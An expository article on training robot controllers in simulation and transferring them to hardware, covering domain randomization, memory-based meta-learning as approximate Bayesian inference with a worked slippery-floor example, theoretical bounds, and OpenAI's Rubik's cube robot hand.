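# Robots controlled by agents that learned to adapt in simulation: unseen situations after deployment

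## Training a learner in simulation and copying it into a machine

Many robots now run on controllers that engineers trained in a computer simulation and then copied into the physical machine. Such a controller is usually called a policy. It is a function, nearly always a neural network, that turns what the robot senses, such as joint angles or camera images, into motor commands. Training adjusts the network's weights, the thousands or millions of numbers that determine which commands it produces from a given input. Most of this training is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a formula called the reward scores each moment of behaviour and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

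Learning by trial and error is slow on a real robot. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, estimate that learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous running on hardware. During that time the joints would wear, and someone would have to stand by to pick the robot up when it fell. Learning from human demonstrations also takes a lot of time and equipment. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, cite the RT-1 project, which needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations. A simulator runs faster than real time and can train thousands of robots at once without damaging any hardware. It can also produce on demand events that a robot in a laboratory would rarely encounter, such as a violent shove.

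### From simulator to hardware

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to walk. The program first creates a simulated world with flat or rough terrain, drawing random values for the robot's mass and centre of mass, the friction of the ground, the settings of the joint controllers and the delay between a command and its effect. It then runs an episode, which is a stretch of simulated time between resets. The robot receives a target speed and turning rate, which change every ten seconds, and the simulator occasionally pushes it. The episode ends after 20 seconds, or as soon as any part of the robot other than a foot touches the ground.

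At each moment, the learner receives a reward made up of fewer than ten terms. It gains points for matching the target speed and not falling, and loses points for leaning, crossing its feet or sending jerky commands. The algorithm adjusts the weights based on those scores, and the cycle repeats. With thousands of simulated worlds running in parallel on one graphics card, the G1 learned to walk in 15 minutes. The engineers then freeze the weights and copy them into the real robot as a file of numbers.

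Varying the simulator's parameters in this way is domain randomization, and the range of worlds it draws from, with their probabilities, is the training distribution. In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that achieve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $\xi$ stands for the parameters of one simulated world, $p$ for the training distribution, $r_t$ for the reward at time step $t$, $T$ for the end of the episode, and $\gamma$ for a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. A world to which $p$ gives no probability adds nothing to this average, so training puts no pressure at all on what the policy does there. The method rests on a bet, which Eschmann (2021), in *Partially Unsupervised Deep Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, states openly: the real robot will be just another sample from the distribution.

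A simulator never behaves exactly like the physical machine, and the difference is called the simulation-to-reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's scores in simulation and on the machine. A policy trained in a crude simulator can still work well on the machine if it tolerates the differences. A policy can also score very highly in simulation because it depends on an error in the simulated physics, and then fail on the machine.

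So copying is seldom the last step. Engineers usually test the policy on the robot, correct the simulator where it doesn't match the robot's behavior, and train again. In her 2019 talk *Learning to Adapt to Dynamic, Real-World Environments*, the roboticist Chelsea Finn complained that this manual work on simulators "defeats the point of reinforcement learning", which was to let robots learn a broad range of skills by themselves. Her complaint is somewhat weaker now, because the researchers He and Xu report that language models can write rewards and randomization ranges that match human-designed ones, although they leave open whether anyone should rely on this for safety-critical choices. Finn's other point, that the real world will always require some adaptation, has held up better.

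### Learning inside an episode

A frozen policy without memory performs poorly with a wide training distribution. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) explains why for quadrotors, drones with four propellers. A nimble drone and a sluggish one may produce the same sensor reading. Since the policy cannot tell them apart, it has to choose the action that keeps the sluggish drone safe, so it flies the nimble one more cautiously than necessary. It would perform better if it could identify during flight which drone it was controlling.

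People adapt this way when they drive an unfamiliar car. The first press on the brake stops the car too hard, so the driver presses more lightly the next time. The driver has remembered how this pedal responded, while the general skill built up over years has not changed.

A network can do something similar if it carries a memory. A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state $h$, from each time step to the next:

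$$h_t = f_{\theta}(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = g_{\theta}(h_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot senses, $a_t$ is the action, and $f$ and $g$ are two parts of the network, whose weights $\theta$ are frozen. If two drones receive the same motor command and one rises fast while the other barely rises, their next sensor readings will differ. This makes their hidden states differ, and therefore their next commands, even though the weights haven't changed.

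This involves two kinds of learning, one nested in the other. Outer learning changes the weights during training, and inner learning is the adaptation that the trained agent performs while it acts. Training on many worlds to get good inner learning is called meta-learning. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) is an early version for reinforcement learning, in which a slow algorithm learns the weights and the network's changing activity holds the state of a fast algorithm. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes RL² as the first landmark among learners that adapt through memory.

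RAPTOR's network has only 2,084 weights and a hidden state of 16 numbers. The team sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors and trained a separate teacher policy for each over a million time steps. At a hundred steps per second, this training amounts to roughly 116 days of flight, which a laptop simulated in about 34 hours. They then trained a single student network to reproduce the teachers' motor commands using only the history of its own readings and actions. They didn't tell the student which drone it was flying or train it to estimate thrust or weight. Yet a linear formula applied to the hidden state predicts a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio, explaining about 95% of the variation in test flights, and the estimate becomes more accurate as the flight goes on. With its weights frozen, the student flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. When an experimenter rested a tool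 on top of one in flight, the drone compensated for the extra load and showed no lasting loss of height.

Giving a policy memory does not guarantee that it will learn to adapt. RAPTOR describes an earlier attempt to train one recurrent policy directly by reinforcement learning, which showed no sign of convergence. In Eschmann's earlier thesis, recurrent policies did no better than plain domain randomization. Any adaptation is also lost when the controller restarts, because the hidden state returns to its starting value and the policy has to adapt again.

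### Where unseen situations come from

An unseen situation is a condition at deployment that the training distribution did not contain. Sometimes the simulator leaves out the relevant physics. Most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, and few model the battery, although a sagging voltage cuts the torque that the motors can deliver. Randomization is of limited help here because, as the survey *World Models* (2026) points out, it varies parameters inside a fixed physics engine, whose structural assumptions may be wrong. Changing the friction, for example, cannot make a rigid leg bend. In a milder case, some of the real drones in the RAPTOR work bobbed slowly up and down, and the team could reproduce the bobbing in simulation only after adding a delay of 10 to 30 milliseconds to the velocity readings. They suspect communication delays and propose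 adding them to future training.

In other cases the simulator has the right physics, but the engineers sampled too narrow a range. *Meta Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-real Domain Adaptation* (Arndt, Hazara and colleagues, 2019) trained a robot arm to hit a hockey puck to a target, using simulated pucks of 50 to 500 grams. A 600-gram puck would be an unseen situation, though the simulator could have represented it. Going outside the training range doesn't always cause a crash. The RAPTOR team tried their controller on a simulated drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, when training had stopped at 5. The drone stayed stable and followed fast paths, but with a substantial error in height. When the team capped the ratio at 5, the tracking became excellent. Engineers can fix this sort of failure by widening the training range, and some projects widen it automatically as the policy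 improves.

A machine can also start out inside the training distribution and leave it later, because hardware wears and breaks. Gears develop play, materials weaken, and heat changes how motors and sensors perform. Finn's talk describes a small legged robot, VelociRoACH, that learned on varied terrain and then had to run with a leg missing, with a payload, and with calibration errors. RAPTOR's training included only drones with four matching propellers, but in tests a drone still flew and followed its path after one, two and then three propellers were replaced with a different type. This is good evidence that RAPTOR tolerates mismatched propellers, but little evidence that it could handle a motor that stops.

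The remaining source is time and chance. An event may be so rare that hardly any training episode includes it, and then it barely affects the average that training maximizes, however grave the outcome. For self-driving cars, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) treats the scarcity of safety-critical events as the root of the safety problem. An event may also come later in a run than any training episode lasted. The G1 trained in 20-second episodes, but a working robot stays on for hours. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, found that recurrent language models can deteriorate sharply on texts longer than those in training, which they trace to hidden states that never arose in training. A short extra round of training from more varied starting states largely fixed the problem. RAPTOR trained on five-second sequences,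 yet it flew for several minutes, until the battery was empty, with no visible decline. A controller with memory may therefore deteriorate when it runs for longer than its training episodes, and only a long test will show whether it does.

### Changing the controller after deployment

In-flight updating means any change to the controller after deployment, in walking robots as well as aircraft. The smallest change is to memory alone, as in RAPTOR. He and Xu describe another example, a humanoid called Digit that walked outdoors and handled disturbances with no change to its weights. The controller still runs from the file that engineers tested, but its behaviour now depends on what has happened since the last reset.

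Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and have a fixed rule, written in advance, adjust a few coefficients around it. If a drone keeps sinking below its target height, for instance, the rule might raise a multiplier on thrust slightly at every step until the error disappears. This older idea is called adaptive control. Because the rule changes so few numbers, engineers can sometimes prove limits on what it will do.

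Retraining the weights on board is a much bigger change, because it produces a policy that nobody has tested. Arndt and colleagues did this with their hockey robot, starting from weights trained in simulation for this kind of retraining. The robot takes a batch of shots (16 in the training setup), and an algorithm then adjusts the policy according to where the pucks stopped. The preparation mattered in simulated trials, where a policy from ordinary domain randomization started out better but got worse as it was retrained under two of the four reported friction conditions, in one of them from the first update.

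The last option is to train on the ground and upload new weights. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) did this in *LeLaR* with the small satellite InnoCube. Operating requirements changed after launch, so they fine-tuned part of the controller in simulation and uploaded the result. Engineers can test an uploaded network before it runs, but this approach adds a delay and depends on the radio link.

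Retraining requires a reward, which a simulator can compute exactly because it holds the full state of its world. RAPTOR's reward uses the drone's true position and heading, and its teachers also received the true speed of each motor. Other simulated rewards rely on a perfect record of every collision. A deployed robot has to work out the reward from its sensors. Arndt and colleagues had to fix a camera to the ceiling because the reward depended on where the puck came to rest, and the arm had no other way to measure this. If such a measurement drifts, the robot will retrain towards the wrong result while its measured reward rises. RAPTOR's student avoids this problem because it receives no reward in flight. A network of the RL² type takes the reward as one of its inputs, so it would need a substitute after deployment.

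Anyone who deploys such a machine therefore faces three questions. Why does it meet situations that were not in its training? How does updating the controller affect those situations, and does it create new ones? How much can anyone verify before deployment and after each change?

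## A worked example: what a trained learner infers about a world it never met

RAPTOR's network could identify the kind of drone it was steering from a few seconds of flight because it had trained on a thousand kinds. When the real machine or floor matches nothing in training, a network trained this way still produces an estimate by the same process. After introducing one piece of theory, this section works through an example by hand to show what that estimate turns out to be.

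### Inner learning as Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference is a rule for revising probabilities as evidence arrives. It starts from a prior, which lists the hypotheses and gives each a probability, and multiplies each probability by how well that hypothesis predicted what happened. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argued that a network with memory, trained across many worlds, comes to approximate this rule without anyone programming it. The training distribution serves as its prior. Let $\xi$ again stand for a world, $p(\xi)$ for its probability in training and $o_{1:t}$ for everything the robot has sensed up to step $t$. The network's forecast is then approximately

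$$P(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t})=\sum_{\xi}P(\xi\mid o_{1:t})\,P(o_{t+1}\mid \xi,o_{1:t}),\qquad P(\xi\mid o_{1:t})\propto p(\xi)\,P(o_{1:t}\mid\xi)$$

The formula on the right gives each world a weight, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The formula on the left averages the worlds' forecasts using those weights.

The proof is simplest for networks that only forecast. After each observation, the network's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to that observation. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes out the key step. Averaged over training, a network's penalty exceeds the smallest possible one by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Bayesian forecast and its own. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical,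 so a network that reaches the minimum forecasts as a Bayesian would. Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to controllers trained on reward, where the policy that best balances gathering information against using it achieves the maximum.

Several conditions have to hold. The network must be able to represent the best solution, its memory must have room for the relevant evidence, and every episode must start from the same memory state. Training must also find the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". The forecasts converge to the truth only if the real world is also among the hypotheses.

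Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 small tasks with known exact Bayesian solutions. In ten of them, a recurrent network forecast coin flips, rolls of a three-sided die or similar random values. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After training on 20-step episodes, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian solutions. The team also fitted a translation between the network's memory and the running counts that the exact solution keeps. The counts reproduced the network's outputs well. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the network also stored unnecessary details, such as the order of heads and tails.

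The tasks in these tests came from the training distribution, so the results support the theory only for worlds like those seen in training. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that when training is less thorough, the gap between the learner's predictions and the Bayesian forecast generally shrinks with more training and a longer observed history.

### The slippery floor

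Suppose engineers train a walking robot on two simulated floors, using each equally often. Each step slips with probability 0.1 on the firm floor and 0.5 on the slick floor. The engineers then deploy the robot on an oily floor, where the probability is 0.9. It slips on nine of its first ten steps.

| Floor | Slip probability | Share of training | Probability of the observed steps | Weight afterwards |
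|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.1⁹ × 0.9 ≈ 0.0000000009 | about 0.000001 |
| Slick | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 | about 0.999999 |
| Oily | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 | 0 |

The odds favour the slick floor over the firm one by about 1.09 million to one. These ten steps are forty times as likely on the oily floor as on the slick one, but the oily floor has a prior of zero, so its posterior stays at zero however much data the learner collects. With each further step on the oily floor, the odds of the slick floor over the firm one grow about fourfold on average, so the estimated slip probability settles at 0.5.

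Counting training episodes gives the same odds. Out of a billion episodes on each floor, about 9.8 million episodes on the slick floor would begin with nine slips in ten steps, compared with about nine episodes on the firm floor. After such a beginning, a network gets the lowest average penalty by giving the next slip a probability of one half.

Suppose a step earns 10 points if the robot doesn't slip and loses 5 if it does, while standing still earns nothing. On a floor with slip probability $s$, a step earns an average of $10(1-s)-5s = 10-15s$ points. The learner expects to gain 2.5 points per step but loses 3.5 on average. Over a thousand steps, it forecasts a gain of 2,500 points and loses about 3,500, although it could have avoided further losses at any time by standing still.

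Training never gave the robot a reason to stop. Walking is worthwhile on both training floors, so a controller trained only on reward wouldn't need to tell them apart. Suppose we add a third training floor with a slip probability of 0.8. A step there is worth −2, so training now rewards stopping. If training uses the three floors equally often, then after nine slips in ten steps the robot assigns the new floor a probability of about 96% and stops. This is the right action, even though its estimate of the oily floor is still wrong. Training may therefore not need to contain the real world exactly, as long as it contains a world that looks similar and where the same action is best.

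Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction for forecasting networks. If a task had zero probability in training and also demands behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture, adapting through memory may fail and someone may have to change the weights. If a network was trained on coins from the full range of biases, a coin whose exact bias never came up would not count as new in this sense.

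Engineers could draw the slip probability from the whole range between 0 and 1. The exact estimate after nine slips in ten steps would then be 10/12, or about 0.83, and the robot would stop. In such a simple case, training on the wider range makes predictions only slightly worse. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one network on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins of every bias. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total penalty over 256 flips was only 2.29 bits lower than the second's, which matches the Bayesian calculation. The difference may be larger for a robot with dozens of unknown parameters.

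On the slippery floor, the learner is almost certain that it is on the slick floor from training, even though all the training worlds fit badly, because the weights only compare those worlds with one another. On the slick floor, the probability of 90 or more slips in 100 steps would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A separate program could use this low probability to raise an alarm, but the Bayesian formula includes no such check.

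Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, describe this as a general property of Bayes-optimal agents, which treat an unfamiliar situation as if they knew the probabilities. They propose training the agent with a committee of other agents whose advice tends to conflict in novel situations, so that the agent can learn what to do when the committee disagrees. This depends on the committee disagreeing, which it probably would not do after nine slips in ten steps, because about 1% of the slick-floor training episodes began that way and every member would have learned the same response.

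### How real networks behave outside their training

The calculation assumes exact Bayesian inference, which a trained network approximates only on the kind of data it trained on. Ortega and colleagues note that when a network receives an input it never received in that memory state during training, the result depends on how the network happens to generalize, which theory does not determine. In experiments, some networks have failed just as the calculation predicts, and others have done better.

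Feder and Urbanke found a case that follows the calculation closely. They used transformers, the type of network behind language models, which reread the whole history instead of carrying a hidden state. The training sequences consisted of 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of coordinates $(U,V)$, and the two coordinates changed independently of each other. For the test, the researchers scrambled the labels, so that the pairs the network read off no longer moved independently. A Bayesian with the training prior can only fit two independent processes to such data. However long the sequence runs, it keeps paying an extra penalty per symbol of about

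$$\big[H(U_{t+1}\mid U_t)+H(V_{t+1}\mid V_t)\big]-H(U_{t+1},V_{t+1}\mid U_t,V_t)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, and the subscripts $t$ and $t+1$ mark the current and the next values of the coordinates. In one setting the formula predicted a lasting loss of 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian was losing 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309. A long history had not freed the network from the assumptions of its training. By the same arithmetic, the learner on the oily floor loses about 0.53 bits per step for as long as it walks.

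Other inputs can make a network depart from the Bayesian pattern altogether. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coin flips and then fed them strings of numbers that stood for neither heads nor tails. Six such inputs, chosen by an optimizer, prepared a network to predict a coin with a bias of 0.2 better than any six real flips could. The method also worked fairly well on an untrained transformer, though performance dropped quickly on sequences longer than those used for tuning. A broken sensor can also send a network readings that never occurred in training, but those readings are not selected to help, so there is no reason to expect them to be useful.

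Networks can also do better than the slippery floor example suggests. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on balls drawn from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mixture of colours. A Bayesian whose prior contains only those urns would treat a new urn as one of the old ones or a blend of them. Networks trained on few urns did roughly this, but those trained on many acted as if any mixture were possible, so they estimated new urns well. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) points out that this shift happens even though memorizing the training tasks would score better in training.

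For intermediate numbers of urns, the ability appeared early and then faded as training went on. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity:

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K^{\beta}$$

$\eta$ is the logarithm of the odds that the network memorizes rather than generalizes, and $N$ is the amount of training. $\Delta L$ is the accuracy that memorizing gains on the training urns, $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is its extra complexity, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the data. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. As $N$ grows, the accuracy term can overtake it, and the network then memorizes. More urns make memorizing more complex and delay this switch more than proportionally, while wider networks memorize more readily. With just these three fitted constants, the formula closely predicted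 the transformers' outputs throughout training.

If robot controllers behave the same way, long training on a fixed list of simulated worlds, such as RAPTOR's thousand drones, could make them worse at handling new ones. Drawing new worlds for every episode avoids the problem. But the new urns came from the same range as the old ones, so the experiment only shows that networks can handle worlds that fall between those they trained on. The oily floor is a harder test because it lies outside the training range. The section on LocoFormer describes a test of this kind for walking robots, with the randomization doubled.

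### Learners that adapt by gradient steps

A learner can also adapt by gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. It measures its error on new data, works out which small change to its parameters would reduce the error fastest, and makes that change. Meta-learning can prepare such a learner by finding starting parameters from which a few such changes are enough. Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, argue that on unfamiliar tasks this has an advantage over a network that adapts through memory. Such a network has learned its whole method of adapting, which may fail on tasks unlike those in training, whereas gradient descent keeps reducing the error on any task. This property is called consistency, and they credit it to earlier work by Chelsea Finn and Sergey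 Levine.

On the slippery floor, such a learner could store its estimated slip probability as an adjustable number $q$, starting at 0.5. With nine slips in ten steps, its average penalty is $L(q)=-0.9\ln q-0.1\ln(1-q)$. Each update replaces $q$ with

$$q-\lambda\,\frac{dL}{dq}=q+\lambda\left(\frac{0.9}{q}-\frac{0.1}{1-q}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size. With $\lambda=0.05$, three updates move the estimate from 0.50 to 0.58, 0.65 and 0.70. Walking stops paying at a slip probability of two thirds, so the third update is enough to show that the robot should stop. Further updates on the same data would bring $q$ close to 0.9. No prior stands in the way, because $q$ can take values that never occurred in training.

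The guarantee is only that small enough steps will reduce the error on the available data until they reach a local optimum, a point that no small change improves. It doesn't cover how much data this takes or how often the robot will fall while collecting it. The robot's behavior also depends on how the policy uses the estimate. If the policy never received a value above 0.5 in training, nobody knows what it will do with 0.70.

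Mendonca and colleagues designed their method around this last problem. It adapts a model of the world by gradient descent and passes the adapted values to the policy, which then trains further on synthetic experience. The program generates this experience by taking recorded situations from the training tasks, choosing a new action in each, and using the adapted model to predict the next state and the reward.

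They tested the method on simulated animals. A two-legged "cheetah" trained at target speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second, then had to run at 2.5 to 3. A four-legged "ant" trained on three quarters of the possible directions, then had to walk in the remaining quarter. Other tests reversed the effect of commands to certain joints, always including one that had never been reversed in training. The method did best in all these tests. It beat earlier methods including MAML, which adapts its policy directly by gradient steps, so consistency in theory was evidently not enough to give good results within the limits of the test. Where the team varied how far the test conditions were from those in training, every method got worse as the difference grew.

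### What theory guarantees about domain randomization

The available bounds depend on the probability that training gave to the real world, written $\xi^*$. For forecasts, Ortega and colleagues give a bound that holds for runs of any length. Compared with a forecaster who knows the real world from the start, an exact Bayesian pays a total extra penalty of at most

$$\log_2\frac{1}{p(\xi^*)}\ \text{bits}$$

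If the real floor is one of the two training floors, the bound is one bit for the whole mission. If the oily floor had made up one training episode in a million, the bound would be about 20 bits, and the oily floor would become more probable than the slick one after roughly 36 steps. When the oily floor's training probability is zero, the bound is infinite.

An exact Bayesian learner would thus benefit from even a tiny share of oily floors, but a trained network may not, because such rare episodes barely affect the average that training optimizes.

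A bound on reward follows from simple averaging. Let $\Delta(\xi)$ be the shortfall in world $\xi$, meaning the best return that any policy could earn there minus the return of the trained policy. A shortfall is never negative, so a single world cannot contribute more than the whole average, and

$$\Delta(\xi^*)\;\le\;\frac{1}{p(\xi^*)}\sum_{\xi}p(\xi)\,\Delta(\xi)$$

This assumes that the real world exactly matches one of a finite number of training worlds. If parameters such as friction vary continuously, any exact value has probability zero. The argument then requires the probability of a small region around the real values and an assumption that the shortfall hardly changes within it. Even when the assumptions hold, the bound can be weak. With a thousand equally likely drones, an average shortfall of 0.1% of the maximum possible return could mean complete failure on one of them.

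Memory reduces the average shortfall. If two training floors have slip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, a policy without memory must treat them alike. It does best by always walking, which loses about 2,000 points over a thousand steps on the worse floor. A policy with memory can recognize that floor within about ten steps and stop, losing about 20 points. The loss from identifying the floor hardly grows with the length of the mission.

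To extend a guarantee beyond the training distribution, engineers have to specify which other worlds it should cover. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, do this by training against the worst distribution $q$ within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the training distribution:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{q:\,D(p,q)\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}\left[\Delta(\xi)\right]$$

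Increasing $\epsilon$ protects a policy against more worlds but makes it adapt more slowly, so the team trained several policies with different values of $\epsilon$. During deployment, the program tries these policies and increasingly uses those that earn more reward. The paper proves that this improves performance under shifted conditions and reports gains on simulated robots. It assumes that the shift stays within a fixed range, and a model learned from the training tasks has to generate the additional worlds. For the slippery floor, the method would help only if that model generated a floor slippery enough to make stopping worthwhile.

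### Longer missions

A mission can also leave the training distribution simply by going on for longer. Suppose a dangerous event occurs on average once per 1,000 hours, independently of what happened before. The chance of at least one occurrence in $h$ hours is

$$1-e^{-h/1000}$$

For a ten-hour test, this probability is 1%. For a year of continuous operation, or 8,760 hours, it is 99.98%, and the expected number of such events is almost nine. A team could test for ten hours, see nothing wrong and still be nearly certain to meet the event in service (the section on verification covers how much testing a safety claim needs). In training with 20-second episodes like those of the G1, the event would occur about once in 180,000 episodes, provided the simulator can produce it. If it depends on a motor that has been heating up for three hours, it will not occur in 20-second episodes, however many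 are run.

Long runs can also put a network's memory into states that never arose in training, as happened with the recurrent language models described earlier. Ortega and colleagues warn of the same risk. Tests of the Bayesian account extend only a short way past the training length. Mikulik and colleagues' networks, trained on 20 steps, still worked at 30. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on 100 coin flips and ran them for 200, with only minor losses for the better tuning methods.

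Even a network that kept a perfect count of slips could be slow to adapt late in a long run. If the floor never changes within a training episode, the learner's prior rules out a change, and old evidence keeps its full weight. Suppose the robot from the example walks 1,000 steps on the firm floor and then crosses onto the slick one. An exact Bayesian learner would need about 720 steps on the slick floor before it judged that floor the more likely one. After only 20 steps on the firm floor, it would need about 14. A short test could therefore make the controller seem quicker to adapt than it would be after a morning's work.

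Feder and Urbanke observed this kind of inertia in trained transformers. They changed the source of the data after 256 symbols without any signal, and the networks' losses jumped, then fell along the same curve as those of a Bayesian predictor that assumes nothing has changed. One remedy is to change the world during training episodes. Genewein and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks were trained on sources that switch partway through and also learned to infer the switches. For a robot, this would mean episodes in which the floor turns slippery or a motor weakens, with enough time beforehand for the robot to accumulate evidence about the old conditions.

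## OpenAI's robot hand and the Rubik's cube

In May 2017, a team at the AI company OpenAI set out to make a human-like robot hand solve a Rubik's cube. A simulated hand could do it two months later, but the real one took until October 2019. A year after the success in simulation, the real hand could still only turn a plain block, according to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the result.

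The team used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial model with five fingers and 24 joints. Tendons move the joints, much as they do in a human hand. The hand stood in a cage where three cameras filmed the object and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips.

Before the work on the Rubik's cube, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a policy with memory to turn a block to one target orientation after another. Each trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. The engineers chose the randomization ranges themselves, such as letting friction vary between 0.7 and 1.3 times its standard value. Over ten trials, the real hand reached an average of 18.8 targets, with a best of 50 and a worst of 1. A policy trained without any randomization averaged 1.1.

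With randomization, a policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach the performance in simulation that it reached in about 3 years without it. The ranges also didn't cover everything, and an edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulator lacked. Choosing the ranges had taken months of adjusting, retraining and testing on the hand. A Rubik's cube, with 26 outer pieces that rub against one another, has many more parameters to set than the block.

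### Automatic domain randomization

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm called automatic domain randomization to choose the range of each simulation parameter. Each simulated world has adjustable parameters $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$, such as the size of the cube, the friction of the fingers and the delay before a motor responds. For parameter $i$, the simulator draws a value uniformly between a lower end $\phi_i^L$ and an upper end $\phi_i^H$. At first, both ends equal the value calibrated on the real hand, so the training distribution contains a single world.

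About half of the episodes then serve as tests at the edge of a range. The algorithm picks one parameter and one end of its range at random, sets the parameter to that value, and draws all the others from their current ranges. It then runs the policy and records the number of successes. Once it has 240 results for the same end, it averages them. If the average is 20 or more, the algorithm moves that end outward by 0.02, which widens the range. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the end inward by the same amount. Otherwise the range stays the same. The count then starts again. The other episodes are ordinary training, with every parameter drawn from its full current range.

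The ranges widen slowly. For cube size, the simulator multiplies the standard size by $e^{0.15\lambda}$, so one step of 0.02 in $\lambda$ changes a 57-millimetre cube by about 0.17 millimetres. By the end of training, the cubes ranged from 49 to 66 millimetres, which took roughly 50 outward steps, or at least 12,000 tests, in each direction. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although the real hand would only experience 9.8. The team hypothesized that a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for so many worlds, so it has to learn to adapt to whichever one it is in.

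To measure how broad the training distribution has become, the team used its entropy:

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\left(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\right)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is measured in nats per dimension. A nat is like a bit, but based on the natural logarithm instead of the base-2 logarithm. The typical width of a range (the geometric mean) is $e^{\mathcal{H}}$. For the broadest distribution in the block experiments, $\mathcal{H}$ was 0.393 and the typical width was 1.48. The team estimated that the manual ranges of 2018 had an entropy of at most −0.348, which gives a typical width of at most 0.71, about half that of the broadest distribution.

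The algorithm cannot widen a range for an effect that nobody modelled, so the team also added random interference. At the start of each episode, the program created a small network with random weights, which altered some of the motor commands and pushed the cube around. This worked better than training an opponent to interfere, probably because random networks interfere in more varied ways.

The tests at the edges push only one parameter at a time to the edge of its range, so worlds in which many parameters are extreme together remain rare. An average of 20 successes is enough to widen a range, even if the policy drops the cube almost immediately in some of the test worlds.

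### The policy and its 13,000 years of practice

The policy was a recurrent network with about 13.9 million weights and a memory of 1,024 units, far larger than RAPTOR's. It acted 12.5 times a second, choosing one of 11 movements for each of 20 joints based on noisy estimates of the fingertips' positions, the state of the cube and the next goal. It received no information about friction, size or weight. In training, it earned rewards for bringing the cube closer to the goal, with a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube.

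For the Rubik's cube, the team trained for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, which together produced about 13,000 years of simulated experience. During training, the engineers improved the simulator, revised the randomization algorithm and changed the network's design. Whenever they changed the design, they trained the new network to copy the old one so that they didn't lose the progress already made. The 13,000 years include the training done before and after these changes, so nobody knows how much experience a second attempt would need.

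### The block results and what ten trials can support

Akkaya and colleagues compared the randomization methods on the simpler block task. They tested each policy in 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones, again with a maximum of 50 successes. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which indicate how much an average would typically vary across repeats of the ten trials.

| Policy | Entropy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the robot | Median on the robot |
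|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original result | – | 43.4 | 18.8 ± 5.4 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, re-run in 2019 | – | 33.8 | 4.0 ± 1.7 | 2 |
| Manual ranges, newly trained | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 12.5 |
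| Automatic, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42 |

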